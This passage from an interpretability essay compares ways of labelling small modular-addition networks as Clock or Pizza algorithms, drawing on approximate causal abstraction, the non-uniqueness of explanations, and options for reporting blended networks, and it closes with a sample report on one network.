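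This view handles in-between networks more naturally than a catalog does, but the obvious quantities still depend on the catalog. The number λ, which runs from 0 for the Clock's envelope to 1 for the Pizza's, comes from the formulas for those two algorithms. A fit will return a value of λ even for a network that uses neither. A single number also can't describe the space, because mismatched phases, multiplication by attention and the doubled-frequency correction can all raise the envelope for opposite inputs but respond differently to interventions.

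Whether trained networks fill the space between the named algorithms is an empirical question. If they form two groups with few networks in between, the names probably mark kinds in Boyd's sense, but if they are spread evenly, any boundary is arbitrary. In the plots of Zhong and colleagues, most networks with circles have either low distance irrelevance or low gradient symmetricity, which looks like two groups.

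Distance irrelevance scores can cluster even when the networks themselves do not. Suppose that λ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each network has one frequency of amplitude 1 and a residual (the part of the correct logit that the formulas miss) with standard deviation 0.03. Distance irrelevance falls below the 0.4 cut-off whenever λ is above about 0.22, so about 78% of the networks would count as Pizzas, even though only 10% have λ above 0.9. To tell whether networks form distinct kinds or just occupy different regions of a continuum, a researcher would need a histogram of the envelopes themselves.

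### A test with a stated tolerance

These positions are easier to compare when a researcher says in advance what a catalog entry should predict and how accurately. A sensible rule is to count an entry as an idealization of a particular network if it predicts, within a stated tolerance, the network's errors, the effects of interventions on its parts, and its behavior under changed conditions.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give a definition that suits this test. They compare a detailed causal model, such as a network, with a simpler one, such as an algorithm. A map τ translates the detailed model's states into the simpler model's states. For each allowed intervention, there are two ways to reach a prediction:

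1. Change the network, run it and translate the result.
2. Translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run the algorithm.

The algorithm is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α if the two results never differ by more than α. If α = 0, the abstraction is exact. Beckers and colleagues say their definition covers idealizations such as the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful for understanding and controlling them.

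For a single frequency, a convenient quantity to predict is the correct answer's logit as a share of its value when a = b. The Clock's prediction is always 1. The Pizza's is u = |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. If the true envelope lies between them, at (1−λ) + λu, the errors are

Clock: λ(1−u)

Pizza: (1−λ)(1−u)

Both errors are largest for opposite inputs, where u is close to 0. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Clock label is therefore acceptable up to λ = 0.1 and the Pizza label from λ = 0.9 upward, and neither is acceptable in the 80% of the range between them. The two labels cover the whole range only if the tolerance is at least 0.5, and then both are acceptable at λ = 0.5.

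Error can reasonably be measured in ways other than the worst case. Beckers and colleagues don't fix a measure of distance, because the choice depends on what a researcher cares about. When the starting conditions have known probabilities, they also consider the average error and the chance of an error above a given size. Labeling a halfway network as either algorithm gives an average error of 0.18, and the error is above 0.1 for 59% of pairs. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to guarantees about the worst case. That preference suits a theory of networks in general, but the worst case is more relevant to a network that might fail on opposite inputs.

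The layer at which a researcher measures the error also matters. Beckers and colleagues prove that the error from an approximation in the simpler model carries over unchanged, while the error from one in the detailed model can grow by up to the largest factor by which τ magnifies a difference. The error can easily grow this way in modular addition, where a tiny share of the variance in the neurons' inputs can have a large effect on the envelope.

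An entry's accuracy can also depend on which interventions are allowed. One can set a room's average temperature to 70°F by warming it evenly or, in theory, by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues suggest weighting each detailed intervention by how likely it is to be the one that implements the simple intervention. A researcher can also "remove a circle" in more than one way, by deleting two embedding dimensions or by switching off the neurons at that frequency. An entry might predict the effect of one method well and the other badly, so its stated tolerance should specify the method.

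### A Pizza, a half-way network and a network without circles

Model A is the easiest case. If neuron biases explain its mismatch with the formula, the plain Pizza's envelope is off by at most about 0.15, and by more than 0.1 for roughly 13% of pairs. The label is then accurate to within 0.2 but not to within 0.1, even though the formula explains more than 99% of the variation. Adding the biases to the formula would remove most of that error.

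An interchange intervention, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one input into a run on another, would test the mechanism more directly. For example, an experimenter could run the network on 1 + 7 on a 12-hour face and replace the activity after attention with the activity from 3 + 5, which has the same sum. In a Clock, this activity encodes only the sum, so nothing changes. In a Pizza, it encodes the midpoint, so the logit for 8 rises from 0 to 0.87. In a half-way network, the logit rises from 0.5 to 0.93.

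The Pizza label also lets us make a strong prediction about what happens when p changes. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59 throughout. If the same architecture is trained with p = 60, which is even, some numbers are exactly opposite each other, as 1 and 7 are on the 12-hour face. A network made only of plain Pizzas can't determine the answer for these opposite pairs, which make up 60 of the 3,600 pairs. If the trained network still gets every pair right, it must contain something else, such as the doubled-frequency correction or a way to treat the two inputs differently.

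The choice of measure matters most for the half-way network. The Clock label explains 97% of the variance and the Pizza label 93%, their worst-case errors tie at 0.5, and the Pizza label is better at predicting failures. Suppose an answer is wrong whenever its lead over the next candidate falls below a fixed threshold, chosen so that a single Pizza circle gets about a third of pairs right, as in Model A. A single Clock circle would then get every pair right, while a half-way circle would get a little under half right, with all its failures among pairs whose members are far apart on the circle. The Pizza label predicts where these failures occur and roughly how many there are, while the Clock label predicts none.

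Neither the Pizza label nor the Clock label accurately predicts the effect of removing a circle from an intact half-way network. In the toy network with frequencies 17, 3 and 44, inputs that differ by 26 are nearly opposite at frequency 17. For these inputs, removing that frequency lowers the correct answer's logit by 0.03 if all three circles are Pizzas, by 1 if all are Clocks, and by 0.51 if all are half-way. Both labels are off by almost 0.5 for the half-way network, so the network fails the test at any strict tolerance.

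A network without circles may fail for a more basic reason. If its embeddings look odd because the principal components mix two perfect circles, a researcher can separate the frequencies with a Fourier transform and test the labels as usual. But if the embeddings really form a line, there is no frequency to put into either formula, so no predictions can be derived from the entries and checked. Calling such a network an imperfect Clock would misdescribe it rather than idealize it. "Unknown" is the more useful label, since most of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained failed their test for circles.

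### When several explanations fit

A test can show that an entry fits a network without ruling out other entries. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of some very small networks. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Starting from the network, they found 85 subnetworks that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. These had an average of 535.8 consistent logic-gate interpretations each. Starting from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match the algorithms' steps to neurons so that every interchange intervention had the predicted effect, with at least one for each algorithm.

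The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found from subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced this number, up to about four gates. The problem persisted in a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid subnetworks.

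XOR has only four possible inputs, so it puts few constraints on an explanation. Modular addition with p = 59 has 3,481 inputs, each with 59 logits. Even so, the Clock and the Pizza explain Model A equally well if judged only by accuracy, since both get every pair right. The logits distinguish them, so an explanation in a catalog should predict more than the network's answers.

The choice of map τ is a separate source of freedom. Geiger and colleagues give an example with four inputs, each 0 or 1. One circuit checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and compares the results. Another circuit makes the first check, computes the final answer in one step, and copies it to the output. The second circuit never stores whether the last two match, but this can always be recovered by comparing its first check with its final answer. An exact one-to-one translation therefore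 turns the second circuit into the first.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that

- there are countably many inputs
- every layer keeps enough information to identify the input
- every layer can produce every output
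- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task.

They also trained such maps in practice. For a task much like the four-input example, they achieved over 80% accuracy on interchange interventions in a network with random, untrained weights. For a language task that requires working out who receives an object, they reached 100% with untrained language models. These networks had not learned anything, so the algorithm must have come from the maps.

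The Clock and the Pizza show how this can happen. Every point inside a circle, except the center, is the midpoint of exactly one chord. When p is odd, no midpoint falls exactly on the center, so the Pizza's midpoint always identifies the two inputs, apart from their order. A complicated enough map could work out the inputs from the midpoint, add their angles and report that the network contains a Clock. (Strictly, a network that only adds its embeddings breaks the second assumption, because 2 + 5 and 5 + 2 produce the same activity. The order doesn't affect the answer, though, so one can count them as a single input.)

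A linear map of the midpoint can produce waves in a and waves in b, but not a wave in a+b. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore lets the researcher distinguish the two algorithms, provided the map is applied before the ReLU layer. After that layer, linear output weights extract waves in a+b from either network, and the networks differ only in the envelope.

Sutter and colleagues stress that the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and that networks may store some of it nonlinearly. They also note that their theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and that this map may be extremely overfitted. Fitting the map on some input pairs and testing it on others helps guard against overfitting, but their own maps passed such a test, so the map's complexity still needs a limit.

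Méloux and colleagues discuss whether non-uniqueness is a problem. Classical mechanics has two standard formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions, so someone who only wants predictions can use either. The Clock and the Pizza, however, make different predictions about which sums fail when a circle is isolated. If two explanations do match on every error, intervention and changed condition within the tolerance, the evidence doesn't favor either, and a report can list both.

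### Four ways to report a blended network

A researcher who finds a blend could report a single label, a weighted mixture, a position on a continuum or a more abstract algorithm. We can compare these descriptions using an imaginary network whose neurons' phases for a and b differ by up to 90° in either direction. The table gives the correct answer's logit at one frequency, as a share of its value when a and b are equal.

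| Report | Quarter turn apart | Third of a turn apart | Opposite | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.41 | |
| "Clock" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| "Pizza" | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| "30% Clock, 70% Pizza" | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| "Phases spread over ±90°" | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0 |
| "Approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem" | none | none | none | none |

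The single label is short and easy to compare across hundreds of networks. "Pizza" is exact for pairs up to a quarter turn apart, which are half of all pairs, but badly wrong for pairs whose members are opposite each other.

The mixture has only a small error, although this network contains no separate Clock or Pizza. A reader could easily take "30% Clock" to mean that 30% of the circles, neurons or input pairs use the Clock. Each of these meanings would describe a different network, so researchers need to state what the percentages are shares of. For example, the split and half-way versions of the toy network are both mixtures, but only the split version has a pure Clock circle that a researcher could isolate.

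Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, developed a type of mixture that divides the inputs among several causal models. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, the model held the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had added them all. Between those layers, no single account of which numbers it had already added was fully accurate.

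Pîslar and colleagues assign each input to the simple algorithm that best describes the network's behavior on it. Inputs that no algorithm describes well go to a trivial model that specifies no intermediate steps. The explanation's strength is the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model, and its faithfulness is its accuracy on interchange interventions. On a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single algorithms covered at most 50% of inputs with perfect faithfulness, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the researchers accepted a faithfulness of 80%, single algorithms and combinations both covered all inputs.

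Some of this gain is automatic, because the method starts with the algorithm that covers the most inputs and then adds others. Each algorithm also has to meet the faithfulness requirement only on the inputs assigned to it. Still, dividing the inputs among algorithms correctly describes some networks. Beckmann and Queloz call language models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel and sometimes override one another. Their example is a circuit that judges whether an argument is logically valid, which other mechanisms can override when the premises are implausible.

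Dividing the inputs would not help with a half-way envelope, because such a network mixes the algorithms within each calculation. By the error formulas above, the two labels are equally wrong on every pair when λ = ½, and at any other λ the same label is better for every pair.

Giving the network's position on a continuum is the most accurate description in the table, but only because the example varies in exactly the way that position describes. In a real network, the researcher would first have to measure the neurons' phases and check that they account for the envelope. If attention also multiplies the inputs, the researcher would have to report a second number for that, and a third if there is a doubled-frequency correction.

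The more abstract algorithm makes no prediction about the envelope, so it cannot be scored in the table. It does predict that the number of frequencies will grow roughly with log p and that a network with only one frequency will have small margins. McCracken and colleagues found single-frequency solutions only rarely, at the edge of the training settings they searched. These predictions hold for Clocks, Pizzas and blends alike, so the abstract description is useful for describing all of them but cannot be used to tell which one a network is.

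These reports are compatible, and the best choice depends on the question. A survey of many networks can use single labels if it states a tolerance and keeps an "unknown" category. A study of one blended network should give the envelope at each frequency, because a reader can calculate any of the simpler reports from it.

### A sample report

Model B shows how to report a network when the evidence is incomplete and its parts resemble different entries:

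> Model B is a one-layer transformer with learned attention that adds numbers modulo 59. Its three largest circles are enough to answer every pair correctly. Its logits are closest to the Clock's. The difference a−b accounts for at most 28% of the variance in the correct answer's logit, and accuracy after circle isolation does not vary with a−b. The envelope at each frequency has not been measured, so the Clock label cannot be given a tolerance. The neurons' inputs are closest to the Pizza's. At frequency 21, two dimensions contain over 99% of the inputs' variance. A few neurons also receive a product of the two inputs from the attention layer, but the size of this product has not been measured, nor have the neurons at other frequencies. If the Clock label holds within a tolerance of 0.1, the envelope for nearly opposite inputs will be at least 0.9 at every frequency. An envelope near 0 at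 some frequencies and near 1 at others would suggest a frequency split. Values well between 0 and 1 would suggest an intermediate envelope, and removing the doubled-frequency waves would then test whether a corrected Pizza produced it.
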